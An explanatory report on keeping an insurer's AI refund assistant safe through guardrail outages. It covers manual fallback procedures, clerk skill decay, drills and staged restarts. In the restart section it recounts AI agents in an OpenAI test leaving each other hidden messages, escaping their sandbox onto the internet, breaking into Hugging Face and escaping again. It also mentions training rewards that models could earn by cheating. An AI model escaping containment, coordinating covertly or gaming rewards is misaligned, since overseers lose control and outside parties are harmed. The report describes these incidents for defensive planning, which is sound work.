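Adding a tester to a working classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. Replacing the classifier with a tester, as a manual fallback does, would have reduced it to 143. Testers blocked about 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Some commands seem to have been difficult for both.

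The testers had a coding task to finish and no instruction to look for danger, which is another reason to expect the insurer's clerks to do better. But the commands were obviously dangerous, while a fraudulent refund can look ordinary. The comparison also leaves out how often either side would have blocked something safe.

Anthropic, which sells the product, also examined sessions from real work that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. A model graded the sessions, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the difference may not be due to the approval method. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems, and Claude Code falls back to manual approval after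 three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

People can lose concentration when they approve one routine item after another, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of Claude's plans. The gap suggests that people review more carefully when they have something substantial to judge, although plans may also contain more to disagree with.

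The insurer could make the clerk's task more concrete by asking for facts instead of an opinion. The clerk would write down the dates and amounts of both charges and the last four digits of the card that paid. If refunds can go only to that card, a thief has much less to gain. This method seems sensible, but the insurer would have to test whether it works. It could include one fake refund request that should be refused in every 50 forms, and stop payments if clerks miss too many of them.

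A spending limit is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The ranking above allows 150 refunds an hour, worth about $12,000 at the usual average of $80. If an attacker filled all 150 places with $499 requests and clerks caught one in seven, the insurer would lose about $64,000 an hour. A limit of $15,000 an hour would leave room for honest refunds and keep the loss below the $25,000 the insurer can accept, provided that someone investigates before raising the limit.

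### What laws and standards require

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, health insurers and some other organisations to have a contingency plan. The plan must cover backups, disaster recovery and an "emergency mode" that keeps critical processes running so that electronic health data stays secure. The rule protects data, so a health insurer could comply and still have no good way to judge refunds by hand. ONC notes that a HIPAA plan would cover many, but not all, of its recommended practices. A company that sells only car insurance would generally fall outside the rule.

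The EU's AI Act covers stopping a system in one article and mentions backup plans in another. Both articles apply only to systems that the law classes as high-risk (for the second, see *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must enable the people overseeing such a system to override its output, where appropriate and proportionate. Suppliers must also enable them to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Cutting the power halfway through a refund would probably not leave the system in a safe state.

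Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to faults, but it does not require a backup. According to *AI Act Documents*, robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation. Neither passage mentions having staff do the work by hand.

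EU lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most of the technical standards that would spell out the duties are still being developed. In the meantime, the robustness guideline from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a section on redundancy and backup plans.

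The insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk under the European Commission's *AI Act*. Annex III of the Act lists some systems that control access to essential services, including those used for credit scoring and for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Returning a duplicate payment is not one of these uses. But insurers in the EU generally also fall under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has required financial companies to have continuity and recovery plans for their computer systems, whether or not those systems use AI.

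The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations have ways to override or deactivate AI systems that don't perform as intended, and make sure people know who is responsible for doing so. It also recommends contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI from outside suppliers. It sets no time limits and leaves the manual work to each organisation.

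### A sample procedure for the insurer

The sheet below covers refunds when the output guardrail or both guardrails have failed. Each red binder should contain a copy, and another should be kept off site. The back of the sheet should list the names and mobile numbers of the managers and their deputies.

**REFUND OUTAGE: WHAT TO DO**

| Time since failure | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 minutes | Anyone on duty | Check that refunds are on hold. If they aren't, press the stop switch. If payments continue, phone the payment processor. |
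| 10 minutes | Payments risk manager, head of the assistant team, claims manager | Speak by mobile phone. Agree what has failed, what still works and when to send the next update. |
| 30 minutes | Payments risk manager | Declare an outage and have the duty team send message 1. |
| 30 minutes | Claims manager | Call in 12 clerks for ten seats. Start with priority 1 and work down the list. |
| 4 hours, or before the shift ends | Claims manager | Bring in a new team with four extra reviewers. Brief the new team in person. |
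| 1 working day | Payments risk manager | Call the outside contractor. Stop taking ordinary refund requests through the assistant, and tell customers how long they will wait. |

**To pay a refund**

1. Take a new numbered form. Write the policy number, the time and your initials.
2. Find both charges in the read-only records. Write down their dates and amounts.
3. Check the payment processor's list. If the customer has already had the refund, don't pay again.
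4. Write the last four digits of the card that paid. Refund only to that card.
5. If the request is urgent, phone the customer on the number in the records.
6. If the refund is over $500, phone the claims manager for approval.
7. Pay, using the form number as the idempotency key. Write down the processor's reference number.

**Stop paying and phone the payments risk manager if**

- refunds reach $15,000 in an hour
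- one card receives more than three refunds in an hour
- you can't open the read-only records or the processor's list.

If a customer may be in danger, phone the emergency services first and then tell the claims manager. Write any mistake in the log, even if you have corrected it.

Keep using this sheet until the payments risk manager sends message 4, "REFUNDS BACK TO NORMAL", even if the dashboard shows a green light.

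## Keeping staff able to do work they rarely do by hand

The sheet in the red binder is based on a clerk judging a refund in about two minutes. A clerk who did the job for years before the insurer introduced its assistant probably could. One who last did it 18 months ago may have lost some of the skill, and one who joined last spring may never have learned it.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem among people who run automated industrial processes. Designers who think of people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" (quoted in Inner Airmanship, *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018). The operator also has to take over when the automation fails. This requires manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to work out what has gone wrong, but the automation has removed most of the chances to practise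 either. An inexperienced operator makes the process swing around its target, while an experienced one corrects it with a few smooth adjustments.

People also tend to take over at short notice and when something is already wrong. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that they may then need to be as skilled and alert as possible.

The argument applies only partly to the insurer. A server failure in East doesn't make the refunds waiting for a clerk any harder to judge. But if an attacker has deliberately overloaded the guardrail, clerks will face the most deceptive requests of the year with very little recent practice.

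### How quickly skills fade

Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined 178 results from studies in which people learned a skill, stopped using it and later took a test. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reports their figures and repeats the analysis for skills that involve physical movement, using studies from the same period.

The table gives the change in performance in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets. A change of −1 means that someone who was average at the end of training would now do about as well as someone at the 16th percentile did then.

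| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, accuracy in physical skills |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | +0.02 (3) | Included in the next row |
| 1–7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
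| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Each row combines different studies of different tasks, most of them artificial laboratory exercises, and some rows contain very few results, so neither column is a forgetting curve. In the first column, people seem to lose more in a week than in one to three months, which can't be how memory works. Both columns show that people lose a lot after more than six months without practice.

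*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's work, is a larger analysis covering 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months on tests of accuracy and about 13 months on tests of speed. If clerks follow the same pattern, they could make more mistakes while still clearing the queue at nearly their old pace, and a supervisor would see the short queue long before anyone noticed the mistakes.

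Those figures come from skills with a physical component, in fields such as medicine, sport and the military, whereas judging a refund is almost entirely mental. Arthur and colleagues found a larger loss for mental tasks (−1.15) than for physical ones (−0.75), so clerks might forget faster. But *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covers only training relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of −0.38 and no clear link with the length of the gap. The insurer could reasonably plan for a noticeable loss within six months, but the exact figure for refunds is unknown.

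Resuscitation is a worrying example because people rarely perform it and have to get it right the first time. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it. A pass mark can exaggerate how much students have forgotten, since they may fail for missing one essential step, but a patient may not survive that mistake.

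How well people first learned the skill also matters, though the evidence is weaker than one might expect. One meta-analysis found that *overlearning*, which means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard, improved retention by 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of this, but 87% of the studies they reviewed didn't report enough information to test it.

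People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In 1906 a researcher named Swift reported practising on a typewriter for 50 days, stopping for just over two years, and then practising again for 11 days. In early experiments like this one, people couldn't match their old performance at first but needed less time to regain it. The insurer's clerks could therefore do five practice refunds at the start of an outage, before they issue real ones. This would take ten minutes, while refunds are on hold anyway.

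### Pilots who could still fly but lost their place

Airline pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's argument because they supervise automation for most of a flight and have to take over if it fails. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew with different combinations of automation, and the researchers recorded each time they strayed too far from their assigned course, speed or altitude.

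Hand-flying held up fairly well. During the arrival phase, pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 2% of cases with the autopilot and 10% without it, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few pilots. Only two of the 16 said that they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director shows the pilot which way to steer.)

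The pilots had more trouble when they lost the computer that keeps track of the route and had to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do but had not practised recently. They missed 16% of their assigned altitudes, and the average error was 4,686 feet. In the hand-flown arrivals, with the computer still handling the route, the average error had been less than 1,000 feet. Pilots also had difficulty recognising instrument failures after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings.

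Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes and tend to last once people have learned them well, while a mental skill "requires you to stop and think about the situation". Similarly, a clerk may still fill in a refund form quickly but fail to notice that a second charge was for a different policy.

Watching the automation wasn't enough to keep the pilots in practice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. How often their minds wandered with the automation on was also linked to their performance on the mental tasks. The study had 16 volunteers and no comparison group of pilots who had always navigated by hand, so it can't show that mind-wandering caused the problem.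 But it suggests that the insurer shouldn't count an hour of watching the refund dashboard as practice.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI itself erodes skill comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to look for *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

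Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

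Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the tool and paid less attention without it. They point to an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI support. But the study was observational, and several other things changed at the same time.

The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those done with AI, mainly because Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

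The colonoscopies with AI give another reason for doubt. In the same three months, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. If AI helps at all, something else was probably reducing detection both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues read these figures differently, suggesting that AI may look more useful in randomised trials than it is because the doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it.

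The drop was also uneven: the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male doctors. Those five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. They had started with an unusually high rate, and unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing has changed. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, could explain part of the drop. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the two centres with the highest initial rates.

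The drop may have mattered less for patients than it first appears, because the number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same at about six per 100 colonoscopies.

### Two studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital in Japan that installed AI in half of its examination rooms and tracked detection for three years. The study involved 53 doctors, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

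| Country | Doctors | When they worked without AI | What they had to find | Rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 19 experienced | On days between AI days | Adenomas | 28.4%; 22.4% |
| Norway | 6 experienced | After AI had gone | Polyps of at least 5 mm | 28.3%; 27.2% |
| Norway | 7 less experienced | After AI had gone | Polyps of at least 5 mm | 31.9%; 36.3% |
| Japan | 53 | In rooms without AI | Adenomas | No decline |

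Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a drop of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. It also counted only larger polyps, and doctors who had become less attentive might mainly miss small ones.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it completely. If reliance on AI is a habit, it may fade soon after the tool is gone. A dip that lasted only a few days could easily go unnoticed in an average over the 100 or so colonoscopies that most of the doctors did afterwards.

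This explanation would matter to the insurer, because the first hours of an outage are more like an AI-free day in Poland than the months without AI in Norway. But the Japanese doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period, and their detection rate without it didn't fall. However, doctors normally improve over three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and the study wasn't randomised.

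Three months of AI use therefore seems unlikely to cause a lasting loss of skill, at least in experienced doctors, though a temporary loss of attention is still plausible. The Polish team described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials in their reply to letters about the study, printed with *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025). None of the three studies tested what happens after five or ten years, when doctors may have done most of their work with AI.

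### When the AI is wrong but still on the screen

People can also perform badly because they trust a check that has stopped working. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which doctors reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong AI advice misled even physicians trained in using AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which doctors found fewer cancers when they merely expected AI support.

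These doctors hadn't lost any skill, so practice alone might not have helped them. The insurer can reduce this risk by changing what clerks see. If a refund form normally shows a green tick from the output guardrail, the software should replace the tick with "NOT CHECKED" as soon as the guardrail misses its probes. A clerk who sees an out-of-date tick may well do worse than one who knows that nothing has checked the refund.

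### Staff who never learned

Refresher training can only restore skills that staff once had. All 16 pilots in the simulator study had received considerable training in flying and navigating by hand before they came to rely on automation. Human Factors 101 notes that people who monitor an automated system may have no hands-on experience from before it was introduced. If a tenth of the insurer's clerks leave and are replaced each year, then five years after the assistant takes over refunds, about 40% of the clerks will have joined since the change.

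People who learn with AI can still become competent without it. The less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps while using AI (39.5%) and were no worse afterwards than before they had it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors, a very small group, and concluded that training with AI improved their later colonoscopies. More importantly, a trainee who uses AI in a colonoscopy still handles the camera and examines the whole bowel, whereas a clerk hired after the assistant took over may never have compared two charges.

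The insurer should find out which clerks have this problem by giving everyone ten practice refunds without warning. Those who once knew the work will probably improve quickly over the next few sessions. The others need training first, perhaps two days with an experienced colleague, and should keep practising after they reach the standard. The experienced colleagues will eventually retire, so the insurer should record them working through difficult cases and explaining what made them suspicious.

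### A practice schedule

Short, frequent sessions are probably better than one long one. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1999) combined 63 studies and found that people who spread out their practice performed 0.46 standard deviations better than those who did it all at once. The benefit varied with the task and the gap between sessions. Twenty minutes a month takes the same time as one four-hour session a year, and a clerk who misses a session or two still won't go six months without practice.

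The insurer's procedure calls for 12 clerks at the start of an outage and a second team of about 16 later, so at least 28 people need to stay in practice. They could practice on the following schedule.

| Exercise | How often | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Short drill | 20 minutes a month | Each clerk judges ten practice refunds, two of which they should refuse |
| Manual shift | 2 hours every three months | Each clerk decides real refunds before seeing the guardrail's verdict |
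| Unannounced hold | 30 minutes, twice a year | The payments risk manager puts refunds on hold, and everyone follows the red binder |

The practice refunds should focus on judgement, because the binder already lists the steps. One form might show two charges of the same amount for different policies. Another might come from a customer who changed their phone number the day before asking for an urgent refund. A clerk who follows the steps exactly would phone the new number, which could belong to a thief.

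On a manual shift, the guardrail should keep running but stay hidden from the clerk. The clerk decides first, the guardrail then checks the refund, and a manager reviews any disagreement before the money is sent. This gives clerks unaided practice while still protecting customers. At 24 refunds an hour, the 28 clerks would handle about 5,400 of the roughly 2.1 million refunds a year this way.

Unannounced holds test how staff cope without time to prepare, which a scheduled drill can't do. If staff know the date, they will reread the binder, charge their phones and make sure the most experienced manager is on duty. At least one of the insurer's two holds should be at night or at a weekend, because the staff on duty then may be less prepared, as they were at the Californian hospital. The team should run one announced hold before any unannounced one, so that basic faults in the plan don't surprise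 everyone at once.

A clerk who misses three monthly drills in a row should come off the call-in list until they complete a refresher. The United States has a similar rule for pilots. Casner and colleagues explain that pilots who have been inactive for six months can no longer fly by instruments, while those who fly by sight, without passengers, can be inactive for almost two years.

### What to measure

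People relearn during a test, so their average score over the whole session will overstate how ready they were at the start. Tatel's analysis stresses the need to separate initial readiness from relearning. If a clerk misjudges three of the first five refunds and none of the last five, the score is 70%, but in a real outage the early mistakes would already have cost money. The insurer should record the first five separately.

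Each monthly session should also measure speed and accuracy together, because people can trade one for the other. If a clerk's average time falls from 150 seconds in January to 100 in March, the clerk may have improved or may have stopped checking the payment processor's list. The instructions should be the same every month, because the results can't be compared if clerks are told "as fast as you can" in one session and "take care" in the next.

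Each monthly drill gives the 28 clerks two bad refunds apiece, 56 in all. If the true catch rate is 70%, chance alone could move the month's result to between about 58% and 82%. A manager shouldn't react to a single disappointing month, let alone grade a clerk on two refunds. Budzyń and colleagues had the same difficulty judging individual doctors, because some had done very few colonoscopies.

Catch rates will probably be higher in the drill than in a real outage. About 2% of real refunds are bad, compared with 20% of practice refunds, so clerks in the drill expect to find some. The manual shifts can give a more realistic catch rate if they include the occasional fake requests suggested earlier.

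Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. The insurer could likewise keep separate performance records for clerks who see the guardrail's verdict and clerks who don't. A combined score could stay high for years because the guardrail catches what the clerks miss.

The useful measures for an unannounced hold are how long it takes to reach the payments risk manager, to get ten clerks seated with working logins, and to decide the first refund. If the first refund takes 50 minutes because nobody can find the password for the read-only records, faster clerks won't shorten the delay.

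### Whether drills are worth the cost

There is very little direct evidence that drills improve performance in a real outage. Practice may have helped at Severance Hospital, where staff rehearsed before the planned shutdown, and in Sweden, where staff there had just spent two days using the backup routines. Neither case had a comparison group without practice. In almost half of the 76 American safety reports, staff had not followed a downtime procedure or had none, which suggests that a written procedure alone isn't enough but doesn't show that drills would have helped.

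The costs are easier to estimate. At $30 an hour for a clerk's time, the monthly drills would cost the insurer about $3,400 a year and the manual shifts about $6,700. The two unannounced holds would add about $500, including 50 cents in goodwill for each of the 240 delayed refunds. The total is roughly $10,600.

Ordinary fraud doesn't justify the cost of the drills. In an eight-hour outage, clerks would pay about 1,200 refunds by hand. If 2% were fraudulent, at $80 each, and the clerks caught none of them, the insurer would lose about $1,900. In a 24-day outage, about $138,000 would be at risk. If practice helped clerks catch another 30% of that, the insurer would save about $41,000, roughly the cost of four years of drills. Most companies probably don't have an outage that long every four years.

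Much of a drill's value may come from finding faults in the plan, such as an expired login or a missing binder, that would stop all the clerks from working. The short drills and unannounced holds would find most of these for less than $4,000 a year. The insurer could replace separate manual shifts by rotating its clerks through the existing approval step for refunds above $500. Someone has to do that work anyway, and the clerks could still decide on each refund before seeing the guardrail's verdict.

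Hospitals have much more reason to practise working without AI, because a mistake can kill someone, but practising on real patients can also do harm. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, if doctors did 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI to stay in practice, about eight more patients would leave with an undetected adenoma. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals that also found a benefit for doctors of every skill level. The experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing from AI, so practice without it by doctors like them might do patients very little harm. Using recorded or simulated cases avoids the problem, and van de Sande and colleagues suggest simulation as one way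 to practise with AI off.

Drills also carry some risk for the insurer, because a real fault could begin during an unannounced hold and staff might assume it was part of the exercise. The payments risk manager should therefore have a stored message, "REAL OUTAGE, DRILL OVER", and nobody should use those words at any other time. The drill should also leave the crisis and emergency numbers in place, because customers who need help won't know it is a drill.

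If clerks still miss half of the bad refunds after several months of practice, more practice may not solve the problem. The insurer could require a second clerk to judge any refund above $200 independently. Two clerks who each catch half would together catch three-quarters if their mistakes were unrelated, and probably fewer in practice. The second review would take time from a team that already has too little.

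## Restarting in stages and dealing with what went unchecked

A guardrail that is responding to requests again may still be broken. By then customers have been waiting for hours and the duty team wants to finish, so they may be inclined to turn everything on at once. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI had its agents back on the internet within about a day.

### A restart that failed

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, running them without their usual safeguards in an environment meant to have no internet access. The agents found a way to leave each other messages and get online through an internal service that supplied software packages, and on 4 July their activity crashed the service. According to OpenAI's later technical report, staff took the service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions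 and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown weakness.

Over the next few days, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff shut the agents down only after the break-in.

The repair fixed the faults the responders knew about. But in late May another team had seen agents using the message board and getting online, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the board or understand its significance. A quick test might also have misled them, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July.

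The hypothetical insurer should therefore ask all the teams that use its assistant whether they have seen anything similar. Any explanation for a fault should also account for when the fault began. A supplier may offer only a phrase such as "an infrastructure issue". Even a real fix may not last, as when ChatGPT's errors returned after the first fix on 3 September. If the cause is still unclear, the insurer can restart, but it should spend longer at each stage and keep its clerks on duty.

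### The order of return

1. Confirm the cause, or record that nobody has found it.
2. Test the check with probes and with the labelled examples.
3. Restore the check before the system it protects. The agent gets its payment key back last.
4. Readmit low-risk work first.
5. Have a named person sign off each stage.

For the insurer, the stages might look like this.

| What returns | Shortest time at this stage | Condition for moving on | Who signs off |
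|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, monitor and guardrails, with test traffic only | 30 minutes | The guardrails catch every probe and pass the labelled test | Head of the assistant team |
| Questions about policies | 1 hour | Every message has a verdict, and the share blocked is normal | Head of the assistant team |
| Refunds up to $100, at most one a minute | 2 hours | A clerk checks each refund and finds nothing the guardrail should have blocked | Payments risk manager |
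| All refunds | Rest of the day | No unexplained alerts | Payments risk manager |

The first stage needs more probes than usual. Sending one a minute for 30 minutes would give about a 96% chance of revealing a fault that affects one request in ten, but only about a 25% chance if the fault affects one in 100. Sending ten a minute would raise the chance of revealing the rarer fault to 95%.

Restarting question answering early restores most of the service, because only 2% of messages are refund requests. It also saves the most money, since an hour of unanswered messages costs about 50 times as much as an hour of delayed refunds.

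In the third stage, a guardrail that was still broken could let through at most $6,000 an hour, or $12,000 in two hours. The clerks should keep working during this stage. Each hour, 240 requests arrive, and the clerks can pay 150 refunds and the agent 60, so the queue grows by only 30 an hour.

The person who made the repair shouldn't approve turning refunds back on, since they will want to believe the repair worked. OpenAI is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The insurer needs only a page stating the cause, the test results, what is still off and who approved each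 stage.

### OpenAI's pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI restarted much more slowly. The dates below come from its technical report, three other OpenAI documents (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Securing our frontier model training environment*), and the posts and news reports described earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
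|---|---|
| 19–20 July | OpenAI stopped the cybersecurity test involved and at first denied its research test environments all outbound network access |
| 25 July | It stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |
| 7 August | It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | It announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold |
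| 28 August | It restarted the large run |
| 1 September | It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| 20 September | A research model escaped from a restricted training environment, which led to a second pause |
| 23 October | OpenAI announced that frontier training had resumed |

OpenAI first stopped frontier model runs in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It "fairly quickly" opened a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes first. OpenAI did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity tests. When it began moving Astra work to the new environments, it prioritized safety and alignment research.

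By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version of the model still in light use. An insurer could make the same mistake by stopping its main assistant but forgetting a pilot project that uses the same agent.

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls after the pause. Forlini reported that work on customer products also continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

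The restart also brought a continuing overhead, because OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed. A cluster of fixed size would therefore do about 17% less of the monitored work. This overhead varies widely between workloads. A company that adds a check after an incident should allow for it when estimating how fast it can clear a backlog.

A model escaped again 23 days after the August restart, despite the weeks of security work that preceded it. The escape may not have involved the restarted run, but it showed that the new security rules had left a gap. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the model's limited internet access to a configuration error. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI then barred internet access for all frontier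 training. It also had its strongest models attack the new environment, and their findings included ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Testing repairs this hard before a restart gives a company a better chance of finding such gaps before a model escapes through them.

### Anthropic's pauses

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing *training environments*, the tasks and scoring systems that models learn from, faster than it could vet them. In April it began its first pause, a planned freeze of about a month on all changes to environments in production. The freeze didn't necessarily stop training.

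During that month, Anthropic rebuilt the underlying software and its review process, while the people who had made the environments tested and fixed them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and re-certified before it could be used in another training run.

After its July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It restarted its own evaluations after it had added the classifier described earlier, searched past transcripts for escapes, and moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Outside evaluations resumed under new rules. Evaluators should verify the settings before every evaluation and first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.

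Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still paused until a person could review them, and others until an updated classifier was ready.

Both companies had an advantage over the insurer because their research could wait, whereas holding refunds for two weeks would create a queue of about 80,000. Anthropic also chose when to begin its April freeze, so staff could prepare, but a guardrail can fail at any hour without warning. The pauses are good evidence that a company can readmit work piece by piece, and that a thorough repair may take weeks. They provide little evidence about how to restart a customer service within hours. There is also no comparison group to show whether the stages themselves prevented any harm.

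### Clearing the queue

Suppose 900 messages are waiting for human review when the insurer restarts. Reviewers can handle 300 an hour, and 200 new ones arrive each hour. With spare capacity for 100 an hour, clearing the queue takes

900 ÷ (300 − 200) = 9 hours

Someone who divided 900 by 300 would promise customers normal service after three hours, which is six hours too early. The clearing time also depends heavily on capacity. If breaks cut the reviewers' output to 250 messages an hour, the queue takes 18 hours to clear. Adding four reviewers, who each handle 30 messages an hour, would cut the time from nine hours to about four.

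If staff take the oldest messages first, nobody waits more than three hours after the restart, because 900 messages is three hours' work and the queue only gets shorter. If they take new messages first, the last of the old ones waits all nine hours. Oldest first is usually fairer, but staff should still pull out urgent cases and discard requests that customers have already settled by telephone.

### Screening what passed unchecked

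If a guardrail failed open, there may be no queue, but messages went through unchecked. The period to search runs from the last probe the guardrail caught before the failure to the first one it caught after the repair.

Suppose that period is three hours. At 12,000 messages an hour, 36,000 went through unscreened. If 0.1% were harmful, there are 36 to find. The insurer runs all 36,000 through a working classifier that flags 90% of harmful messages (its *recall*) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

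36 × 0.90 ≈ 32 harmful messages flagged

35,964 × 0.01 ≈ 360 harmless messages flagged

Staff then have about 392 flags to read, which takes 13 hours at two minutes each. Only one flag in 12 is a harmful message, and people reading that many false alarms will probably miss some of the harmful messages. If the same reviewers are also clearing the queue of 900, the extra flags extend that work from nine hours to nearly 13.

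Staff should start with flagged conversations in which the agent sent money or revealed personal data. The payment processor may still be able to cancel a recent refund. Conversations in which the agent was merely rude can wait until the next day.

The number of flags can indicate an attack before anyone reads the flagged messages. If attackers had discovered the outage and 1% of messages were harmful, the classifier would flag about 680 instead of 392. If the total is that high, the insurer should bring in more reviewers and put refunds back on hold.

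The classifier would miss about four harmful messages. A random sample of 300 unflagged messages would contain none of the four about 97% of the time. A clean sample would show only that the rate of harmful messages among those unflagged is probably below 1%, which still allows for more than 350 harmful messages. It would be more useful to run known harmful examples through the classifier and measure how many it misses. If the original fault was in the classifier's judgement, the insurer should screen the messages with a different classifier.

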